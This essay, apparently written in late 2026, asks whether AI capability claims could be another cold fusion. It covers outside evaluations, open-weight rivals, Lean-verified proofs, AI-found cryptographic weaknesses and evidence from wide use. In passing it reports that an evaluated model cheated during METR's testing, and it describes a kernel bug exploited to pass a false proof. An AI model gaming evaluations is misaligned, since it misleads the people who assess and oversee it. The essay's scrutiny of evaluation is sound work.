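Blaming a failure on the prompt is not convincing when nobody says what the right prompt would have been, or when the right prompt turns out to contain half the answer. Trying many prompts on the test itself and keeping the best result is not valid either, which is why METR makes its adjustments on separate practice tasks. Even so, an honest success under documented conditions shows that a system can do the task, while a failure shows only that it did not do it with that setup. Outside scores are therefore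 better at establishing that an ability exists than at ruling one out.

### How independent are the testers?

"Independent" can mean that the developer does not pay the tester, does not control access to the model, has not seen the questions, or cannot stop publication. Few tests meet all four conditions.

METR is supported by donors, including the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts that program's contribution at $17 million and reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for evaluations. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This in-kind support is valuable because testing an agent on long tasks takes a great many tokens, but a developer could stop providing it.

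Before a model's release, the developer decides who can see it. Latent.Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a well-known skeptic, also thought the model looked impressive, but complained that enthusiasts got early access and skeptics did not. The complaint is fair, because a company confident in its model would lose little by giving its critics a week with it.

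The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the conditions that can come with such access. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and written advice on setting up the harness. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of METR's conclusions. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The published report includes findings unfavorable to OpenAI, above all the cheating, but readers can't know about reports that a developer did block. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1,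 a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations to which METR's staff have contributed. A rule that testers may always publish their conclusions would be worth more than any of the other improvements.

METR exists to inform the public about the risks of advanced AI, which gives it a reason to find AI impressive, so its method deserves a close look. METR makes that fairly easy by publishing its analysis code and raw data. In its March note, it reported that most reasonable changes to the analysis would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, which an organization trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to volunteer.

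A developer has the most control over outside evaluations before it releases a model, and little after. Once a model is public, METR's policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind, and it is free to publish anything based only on public information. Anyone else with an account and enough money for the tokens can run their own tests.

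## Can outsiders reproduce or check the results for themselves?

A tester who pays for an account still depends on the developer, because the model runs on the developer's computers. Outsiders can reduce that dependence in three ways:

1. They can run the same system again, on their own machines.
2. They can build another system and see whether it has the same abilities.
3. They can take something the system has finished, such as a mathematical proof, and check it without trusting the system or the people who built it.

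Cold fusion failed all three checks. Laboratories that received complete cells from others usually found no excess heat, and most of those that built their own cells and published the results found none either. The closest thing to a finished product was the particles that fusion produces. Physicists can count these whatever they think of the cell, and they found far too few to explain the claimed heat.

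LK-99 failed the second check because other laboratories made the compound and found no superconductivity. The first check hardly took place because the Korean team did not circulate its sample. Nobody made anything from LK-99 that would have allowed the third check.

### Running the same model again

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer lets anyone download the list, the model is called open-weight. Everyone with the same file has the same model, while the palladium electrodes used in cold fusion experiments were never quite identical. Testers can largely switch off the randomness in the model's answers, or run it many times and compare success rates.

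Downloading a model also rules out some kinds of cheating. The developer can't see the test questions, change the model between tests or withdraw it after a bad result. If the computer has no internet connection, the model can't pass hard questions to a person or a better model, so its answers can come only from the downloaded file and the tools the tester has provided.

Anyone with a great deal of hardware can run an open-weight model and check its results. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about eighteen processors with 80 gigabytes each. Universities, companies and governments can rent such machines. A cold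 fusion cell cost far less, but people failed to get it to work for reasons other than money.

Outsiders can repeat a test on a closed model only while the developer keeps that version available. When the research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models from several years, it used fixed versions of the closed ones that their developers still offered online. This is a reasonable substitute for having a copy of the model, though testers must partly trust that a version with the same name is still the same model.

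Outsiders who download a model's weights can find out what the model does. The weights do not include the training data, however, so outsiders cannot easily check whether that data contained the test questions, and few could afford to repeat the training.

### Rivals a few months behind

The second check requires a different laboratory to train its own model and get similar abilities. Open weights help here too, because outsiders can confirm that the second model exists and does not pass queries to the first.

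The usual measure of how far an open-weight model trails closed models is how many months earlier a closed model reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, tracks this lag over time using Artificial Analysis' scores. The lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and later fell to between two and three and a half months. The best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

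Other testers used their own tasks. Epoch AI compared open and closed models on its general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate finding on cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measured cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, the American government's testing center, published an overall figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

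| Measured by | Abilities | When | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | general, GLM-5.2 only | 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | general, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | April 2026 | about 8 months |

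The figures differ because the tests, models and dates differ. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR found for models released since 2023, the leader would manage tasks about 1.6 times as long as those of a model three months behind, and about 3.6 times as long as those of a model eight months behind. Those gaps matter a good deal to customers and militaries, but for the comparison with cold fusion, it matters much more that every estimate is under a year. By 2004, cold fusion's critics had waited fifteen years for a second laboratory that could produce the heat on demand, and most of that year's reviewers thought that none could.

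CAISI's results are useful partly because the US government wanted Chinese models to do badly. When NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". That kind of pressure might lead CAISI to exaggerate how far Chinese models trail, but it gives CAISI no reason to credit them with abilities they lack.

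CAISI has recorded fairly steady progress. On agentic cybersecurity and software engineering tasks, it placed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking below even older American models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, but ahead of earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed at the time, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included sections on the developer's results beside its own, which makes disagreements easy to spot.

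The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary cybersecurity tests. The Decoder adds that neither Chinese model produced a full exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators could confirm this by checking whether it had completed the last step, whereas cold fusion experimenters had to infer their reported successes, which were about as rare, by subtracting the energy they put in from the energy that came out.

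Epoch AI, the British institute and the nonprofit SaferAI, all outside the American government, have reached similar conclusions. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Official testing has been patchy, though. A former American diplomat complained in Just Security that CAISI's results for DeepSeek-R1 had languished inside the government, even though CAISI tested the model within a week of its release.

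### Copied answers and shared tests

These rivals are not fully independent. A laboratory can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. Laboratories also read the same papers and aim at the same benchmarks. If companies agree because they copied one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

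AI laboratories do copy from one another, but this only slightly weakens the evidence that the abilities are real. Scientists who replicate an experiment nearly always follow somebody else's recipe, as did those who confirmed the copper-oxide superconductors after 1986. Following a recipe reproduces an effect only if the effect is real. Laboratories that faithfully followed LK-99's recipe got a material full of copper sulfide instead of a room-temperature superconductor. Similarly, a model trained on another model's answers has acquired an ability if it can solve problems that were not among them. This kind of training, called distillation, does undermine any claim that the second laboratory could have produced the ability alone, so a heavily distilled model is somewhere between a rerun of the first system and a second discovery.

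Shared tests are a bigger problem, because they could produce the same mistake everywhere, as copper sulfide did with LK-99. If every company trains its models toward the same public benchmarks, all their scores could rise without much improvement in the models' abilities.

*How far behind are open models?* compares nine benchmarks whose questions are public with eight whose questions are private. Open-weight models trailed the leading models by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten on the private ones, so the public benchmarks make the gap look about four months smaller. Public benchmarks may also inflate the leading models' scores, which a comparison between the two groups can't detect. But if open-weight models did well only because the questions were public, they should have trailed by much more than ten months on the private benchmarks.

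### What a proof checker can confirm

The third check doesn't require knowing who copied whom. It works best for mathematical proofs, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on where it came from.

In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a theorem only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. It applies the same rules whether the author is an expert, an amateur or an AI model. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean flags any theorem that depends on one.

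The kernel confirms that the proof proves the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, has a good example. Fermat's Last Theorem is roughly the claim that no whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write in Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

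This looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless here because the kernel will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove than the real theorem. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully, five of which appear to establish that 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks catch the files that add an axiom, leave a gap or skip the kernel. Three files with misleading definitions pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

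Lean code released with a paper may not cover the paper's main theorem, so a reader has to check which result it proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

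Reading the statement is sometimes a big job. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, in which the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works. If someone had accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

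Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean check need not validate the proof in the accompanying paper. When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it may replace a bad argument with a different one that works, without flagging the change. They show, for example, that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. An accompanying Lean file is therefore not enough reason to trust a written argument, but the mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem if the Lean statement is correct.

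### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker. The proof was invalid. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and a different bug in a week-old version of nanoda let it through. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that another user had isolated the problem by 28 July and that Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report.

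Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, concluded that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed two bugs in two programs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a pioneer of proof-checking software, was more skeptical and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Both points are fair. A second checker adds protection only if its bugs are different, and someone deliberately looking for bugs can look in both.

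Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which the model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. Still, to get a false theorem past both programs, someone would have to exploit a fault in con-leche that its proof failed to exclude. A single command now runs a proof through all the checkers that come with Lean.

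In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is about 250,000 pages long (WP Tech, *Claude mógł właśnie rozwiązać wielką zagadkę matematyki. Dowód ma 250 tys. stron*, 2026), too long for anyone to check by reading. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how other people rushed to check it with con-leche, one of the new checkers. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

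### The invariant subspace problem, checked step by step

A much shorter proof shows what the check involves. Rotating a plane by 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x). With complex numbers as coordinates, the rotation sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is i times (1, −i), so it maps the line through (1, −i) to itself. In any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation with complex coordinates has at least one such line. Mathematicians call a line, plane or larger flat piece of the space an invariant subspace if the transformation maps it into itself.

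The invariant subspace problem concerns infinite-dimensional spaces. The standard example is ℓ², the space of all infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. A bounded operator on ℓ² is a linear transformation that never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. The problem is whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. A subspace is closed if, whenever vectors in it approach a limit, the limit is in it too.

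The problem is hard because the subspace must be closed. Without that requirement, the answer is easily yes. Take any nonzero vector x and apply the operator T repeatedly to get x, Tx, T²x and so on. The finite linear combinations of these vectors form an invariant subspace, which can't be all of ℓ² because no countable list of vectors can generate ℓ² through finite combinations.

People had worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes. Someone found a gap in their argument within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to show that the answer is no in a broader class of spaces, posted another argument that it is yes in the narrower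 class considered here. Other mathematicians have not endorsed it.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves there is an operator on ℓ² with no closed invariant subspace except the two trivial ones. Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler operators, each based on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last. The proof then assumes that a nontrivial closed invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

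Four days later, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reported an outside check of the Lean version. The audit had these main parts:

1. The auditors traced the formal statement back to the basic definitions in Lean's standard mathematics library. They confirmed that it concerns bounded operators and closed subspaces on ℓ², not the broader class of spaces in which mathematicians already knew the answer. They also wrote the statement again without using any of Anthropic's definitions.
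2. They rebuilt the proof from its source files in a clean environment, without running the scripts that Anthropic had supplied.
3. They went through all 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items on which the result depends. They found no gaps, and no axioms beyond the three standard ones.
4. They ran three separate checkers, and all three accepted the proof.
5. They tried to make the check fail. When they left a necessary axiom off the permitted list, the checker rejected the proof. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the proof no longer worked, as it shouldn't, because that version of the claim is false.

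The last step, seeing the checker reject something, is the most reassuring, because a checker that accepts everything would also have accepted the real proof. It serves the same purpose as making LK-99 without copper sulfide and finding that the signal disappears.

Anyone with a decent computer can repeat the auditors' check. The Lean development is 3,753 lines long, short enough for a specialist to read. It differs from the paper in some places. Matemáticas y sus fronteras mentions that the Lean proof uses a weaker kind of limit to construct the operator, and that one estimate has an extra factor of two. These differences affect the proof but not the statement of the theorem. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also published a walkthrough of the construction.

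### Why the answer cannot have been memorized

A model can score well on a test because the answers were in its training data, but it can't do that with a problem nobody had solved. The best-known recent attempts on ℓ², from 2013 and 2023, both argued for the opposite answer, so a model that repeated what it had read would probably have got it wrong.

Claude did build on earlier work. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from an OpenAI result that had settled a related but weaker question the previous month. Claude changed how the parts of the operator fit together and had the full proof nine days later. Human mathematicians work in much the same way, and memorizing the weaker result would not have supplied the step it lacked.

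A proof checker also can't establish who found the proof. The account of how Claude found it comes from Anthropic, whose researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. A suspicious reader could think they contributed more. Results from people outside the AI companies make this less plausible. For example, *A very ample lattice polytope with a non-unimodal $h^*$-vector*, by the mathematician Nill and colleagues (2026), presents a shape that answers two open questions in geometry and credits ChatGPT 5.6 Sol with finding it. Nill and colleagues had no product to sell, and the public could use the same model.

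Specialists already act on this kind of evidence. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says, roughly, that any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron are connected by a path of fairly few edges. Kalai, who had posed the problem for open collaboration in 2010, welcomed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports not having looked at the proof but believing it because of the Lean certificate. Nobody could check this counterexample by building it. Huiberts passes on an AI estimate that the number of dimensions of the smallest one is itself about 10¹⁹ digits long.

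The comparison with cold fusion requires the announced results to fail when outsiders examine them, and these results have not failed. However, a correct proof does not show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

### Proofs about software

The same method works for computer programs, where the theorem is that the program can never do a particular bad thing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem on the project. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found, since nobody can prove that a faulty program is safe.

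Here too, people have to read the theorem's statement. The theorem assumes that the set theory behind it is free of contradictions, and it covers only con-leche's own code, not the compiler and other software that turn the code into a running program. To guard against faults in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions, so a proof that passes both is safer than one that passes either alone. Within those limits, the theorem gives users better grounds for confidence than ordinary testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

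### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

One recent case falls between a result anyone can check and one nobody has reproduced. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies told the US government before the announcement and saw no immediate threat to the public.

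They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. On its face, this looks bad, because Pons and Fleischmann also announced a sensational result and withheld the details, and other scientists were right to hold that against them.

Two days before the joint statement, however, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told journalists of a discovery, saying it "is new, and that discovery is valid". The American National Security Agency (NSA) had just warned of discoveries by AI companies that affected cryptography in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse also confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and posed no immediate threat. He would not identify the algorithms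 or say who had made the discovery. His comments can be linked to the companies' findings because the companies wrote in the joint statement that the NSA's announcement had referred to those findings.

This confirmation is useful but limited. The British center learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe how anyone had checked it. British experts may have gone through the mathematics themselves or relied on American colleagues. Whitehouse also spoke of a single discovery, while the companies wrote of weaknesses in the plural. "Separately found" is weaker evidence than it sounds because the companies did not state that they had found the same weaknesses.

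Even so, this is a much better position than cold fusion was in in March 1989. Pons and Fleischmann had no outside laboratory with full access to their work that would vouch for it, whereas here a government agency with relevant expertise has called the result valid. The companies also have good reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it could help attackers before defenders have replaced the affected systems. Anthropic had published its findings when the danger was smaller. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme and in a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

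People with access to the findings are also acting on them. Both companies have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, and the NSA has urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. Such expensive steps make a publicity stunt unlikely, but they don't prove that a claim is true. The state of Utah, for example, paid for cold fusion research.

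For now, the public has to rely on the companies and the two governments. The companies could reduce the need for trust without revealing anything dangerous by publishing a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the full text. They would need to use an algorithm they have not broken. Once they released the text, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. The joint statement contains no such fingerprint.

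## Does wide use show that a technology works?

More than a billion people now use AI, but few will ever rerun a benchmark or check a Lean proof. Most users are therefore more familiar with AI's wide use than with its measured results as evidence against the skeptics. Cold fusion and LK-99 never had users, but wide use alone does not show that a technology works, since some products that did not work kept their users for years.

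### How many people use AI, and for what

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, its chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The subscriber total includes business plans, so employers pay for some of those subscriptions.

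OpenAI's user figures count accounts and browsers, which slightly overstates the number of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone with two email addresses counts twice, as does someone who uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites outside estimates from Similarweb, a traffic-measurement company. In August 2025, the ChatGPT app had more than 550 million monthly users and nearly 500 million devices visited the website, with some overlap. OpenAI had counted 700 million weekly users at the end of July. The outside figures are too rough to confirm OpenAI's number, but they show that it is in the hundreds of millions.

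A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Goldman Sachs and reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article puts the share above 60% in computing and publishing. A business counts as using AI if it has done so in the past two weeks "in any business function". Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so older figures are not comparable.

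A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot therefore counts as much as a firm that has reorganized around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions. At the time, the 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms use it more.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work, including those who use it only a few times a year. About 32% use it at least a few times a week, and 16% use it daily. The daily figure is better evidence that some employees rely on AI than the 53%, which mostly shows that people have tried it.

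Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, used software to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information, or writing. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. The sample left out business plans and the separate tools that many programmers use, so it understates how much people use AI for programming.

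Surveys count people instead of messages. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

People also keep using ChatGPT, which is better evidence that it works than the number who sign up. Messages from its earliest users fell somewhat during 2023, then rose to a new high by 2025, whereas use of a fad usually rises and then falls.

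### Three products that did not deserve their users

The ADE 651 was a plastic handgrip with a loose antenna, which the British businessman James McCormick sold as a bomb detector. In *R -v- James McCormick*, Hone (2013) sentenced him to ten years in prison for fraud and put sales at over 7,000 devices, at $2,500 to $30,000 each. The devices cost less than $50 each to make and were no better than chance at finding explosives. Iraq's interior ministry bought 800 for $32 million in 2008, or $40,000 each, and then a larger batch for $53 million, according to Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless*.

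Hone accepted that Iraqi checkpoints had other detection devices. But a report carried by LAist describes a dozen checkpoints in Baghdad where soldiers relied on the ADE 651 alone because they had no training in anything else.

Many of those soldiers believed in it, although their lives depended on it, because its failures were hard to notice. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, a device that never reacts will be right about the other 9,999. If the last car then explodes across town, nobody can say which checkpoint let it through. When the device did visibly fail, its defenders blamed the operator, who supposedly needed to be rested and have a steady pulse. A simple test gave better evidence than all this experience. Two Iraqi employees of *The New York Times* drove through nine checkpoints with two rifles and ammunition in the car, and no device detected them.

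Other users knew the device did not work but kept using it. In Al Arabiya's *Iraq still uses phony bomb detectors* (2013), published when McCormick was already in prison, a Baghdad policeman calls the device "a 100 percent failure" and says he cannot disobey orders.

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. From 2013 it sold tests through Walgreens pharmacies, mostly in Arizona, before outside scientists had published any assessment of its machine. According to the Arizona attorney general, about 176,000 people in the state bought some 1.5 million tests, and Theranos later voided or corrected about a tenth of the results. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, but not patients.

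Theranos used its own machine for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered, and ran the rest on equipment from established manufacturers. Customers who got correct results therefore often learned nothing about whether Theranos's machine worked. In AI, running an open-weight model offline rules out this kind of substitution.

The third product is the most relevant because it was a predictive model and became widely used without anyone having to lie about it. Epic, whose medical-records software many American hospitals use, supplied them with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when University of Michigan researchers published an outside validation in June 2021.

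The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, and the researchers found 63%. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model raised alarms for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

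Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan study, using records from before the overhaul, showed how the original could have looked so much better than it was. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the study used scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when it used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when it used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. As with LK-99, the signal was real but came from the wrong source, which in this case seems to have been signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

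Doctors and nurses had seen these alarms for years, but an alarm seems correct when the patient already looks ill, and staff have nothing to notice when an alarm fails to go off.

### When use is good evidence

Use is evidence that something works only to the extent that people would have stopped if it didn't. Iraqi policemen would have carried the ADE 651 in either case, so the fact that they carried it should not change anyone's estimate at all. People are likely to abandon a product that fails under four conditions:

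1. They soon see whether the output is right.
2. Errors cost them something.
3. They have alternatives.
4. They chose the product themselves, or the person who chose it also uses it.

| Product or use | Errors soon visible? | Errors costly to the user? | Alternatives? | Buyer is the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE 651 | No | Yes | Not for men under orders | No |
| Theranos tests | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
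| Epic's sepsis model | Rarely | More to patients than to staff | Yes | No |
| AI: code | Often | Yes | Yes | Often |
| AI: translation | If the user knows both languages | It varies | Yes | Usually |
| AI: medical advice | Rarely | Yes | Yes, at a higher price | Usually |
| AI: companionship | Enjoyment yes, harm no | It varies | Yes | Usually |

If users can't see a technology's errors, the other conditions do little to show that it works. Theranos's customers mostly chose the tests themselves, could have gone elsewhere and had every reason to care about mistakes, but they couldn't tell when a result was wrong.

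Wide use is the best evidence that AI works when the task is writing **code**, because the person who asked for a program can see it crash. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, White describes a short ChatGPT script that worked once White had filled in a file name, and a coding assistant that suggested so much plausible but useless code for a browser extension that White turned it off. Markets are supposed to work this way, with users dropping what fails, but the ADE 651 never went through that test. Code that runs can still be insecure or hard to maintain, and users may discover this late or never. Programmers' heavy use of AI is therefore strong evidence that it writes working code, which is enough to separate it from cold fusion, but weaker evidence that the code is good.

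Wide use is mixed evidence that machine translation works, because the people who need it most are the least able to check it. Someone bilingual who uses a model to save typing will notice a wrong word. A tourist who orders from a mistranslated menu will notice when the wrong dish arrives, but someone who signs a mistranslated contract may not find out until a dispute reaches court. Such errors are also harder to suspect now, because modern output is fluent, while older software's was garbled.

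The popularity of chatbots for medical advice shows very little about their accuracy. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of American adults said they used chatbots for health, and 95% of those found the information at least somewhat helpful. But most minor complaints go away by themselves, so even people who get bad advice often recover. Price also explains some of the use, since 22% of adults gave low or no cost as a reason for using chatbots. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result can still ask the doctor about it. The 15% of adults who use one to help decide whether to see a doctor are at greater risk, because if they are wrongly told to stay home, they miss the doctor who might have caught the mistake. The advice may still be good, but finding out takes trials that compare it with what happened to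 patients.

People's repeated use of a companionship chatbot is about the best evidence there can be that they enjoy talking to it, because nobody else can judge that. But it hardly shows whether the chatbot makes them less lonely over a year, since people also keep using things that harm them, such as cigarettes.

### Satisfied users can be wrong

Chatterji and colleagues also had a model judge from each user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. Good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025. Across the whole sample, the ratio was above seven for self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. The ratio was lower for tasks where there was more to get wrong and faults were easier to see. Programming and image-making may also have been harder for the models of the time,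 but these ratios are not a reliable ranking of what AI does best.

People are no better at judging how much they gain. In Gallup's May 2026 figures, 65% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A person can see from one observation that a program runs, but judging whether AI saved time requires a comparison with how long the same job would have taken without it. The popularity of AI is therefore much better evidence that it can do things than that it saves time.

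### Working and being worth it

Some prominent critics accept that AI works. White, a writer known for criticizing cryptocurrency, compares it to an "inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern" who is useful for proofreading and especially for coding. White thinks that critics who call AI useless weaken their own case, because readers who have benefited from it will stop listening. White objects that the benefits are too small to justify the harms, including electricity use, badly paid data work, lost jobs, and large amounts of junk text and fake images.

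White's examples date from about April 2024, and White's estimate of what AI can do is out of date. White wrote that AI would not design a whole project, but Epoch AI and METR have since found with MirrorCode that agents can recreate programs that would take people weeks. The benefits are therefore larger than White allowed, but this doesn't settle the argument, because greater ability can also add to the drawbacks.

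White also asks whether anyone needed the work. If one person uses AI to expand a note into an email and another uses AI to shrink it back, both are satisfied users, but nobody has gained much. Spam is worse, because it benefits the sender and burdens the readers. Use shows at most that a product does something its users want, not that society is better off. The question of social benefit never came up with cold fusion, because the technology never got far enough to have side effects.

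### What use adds to measurement

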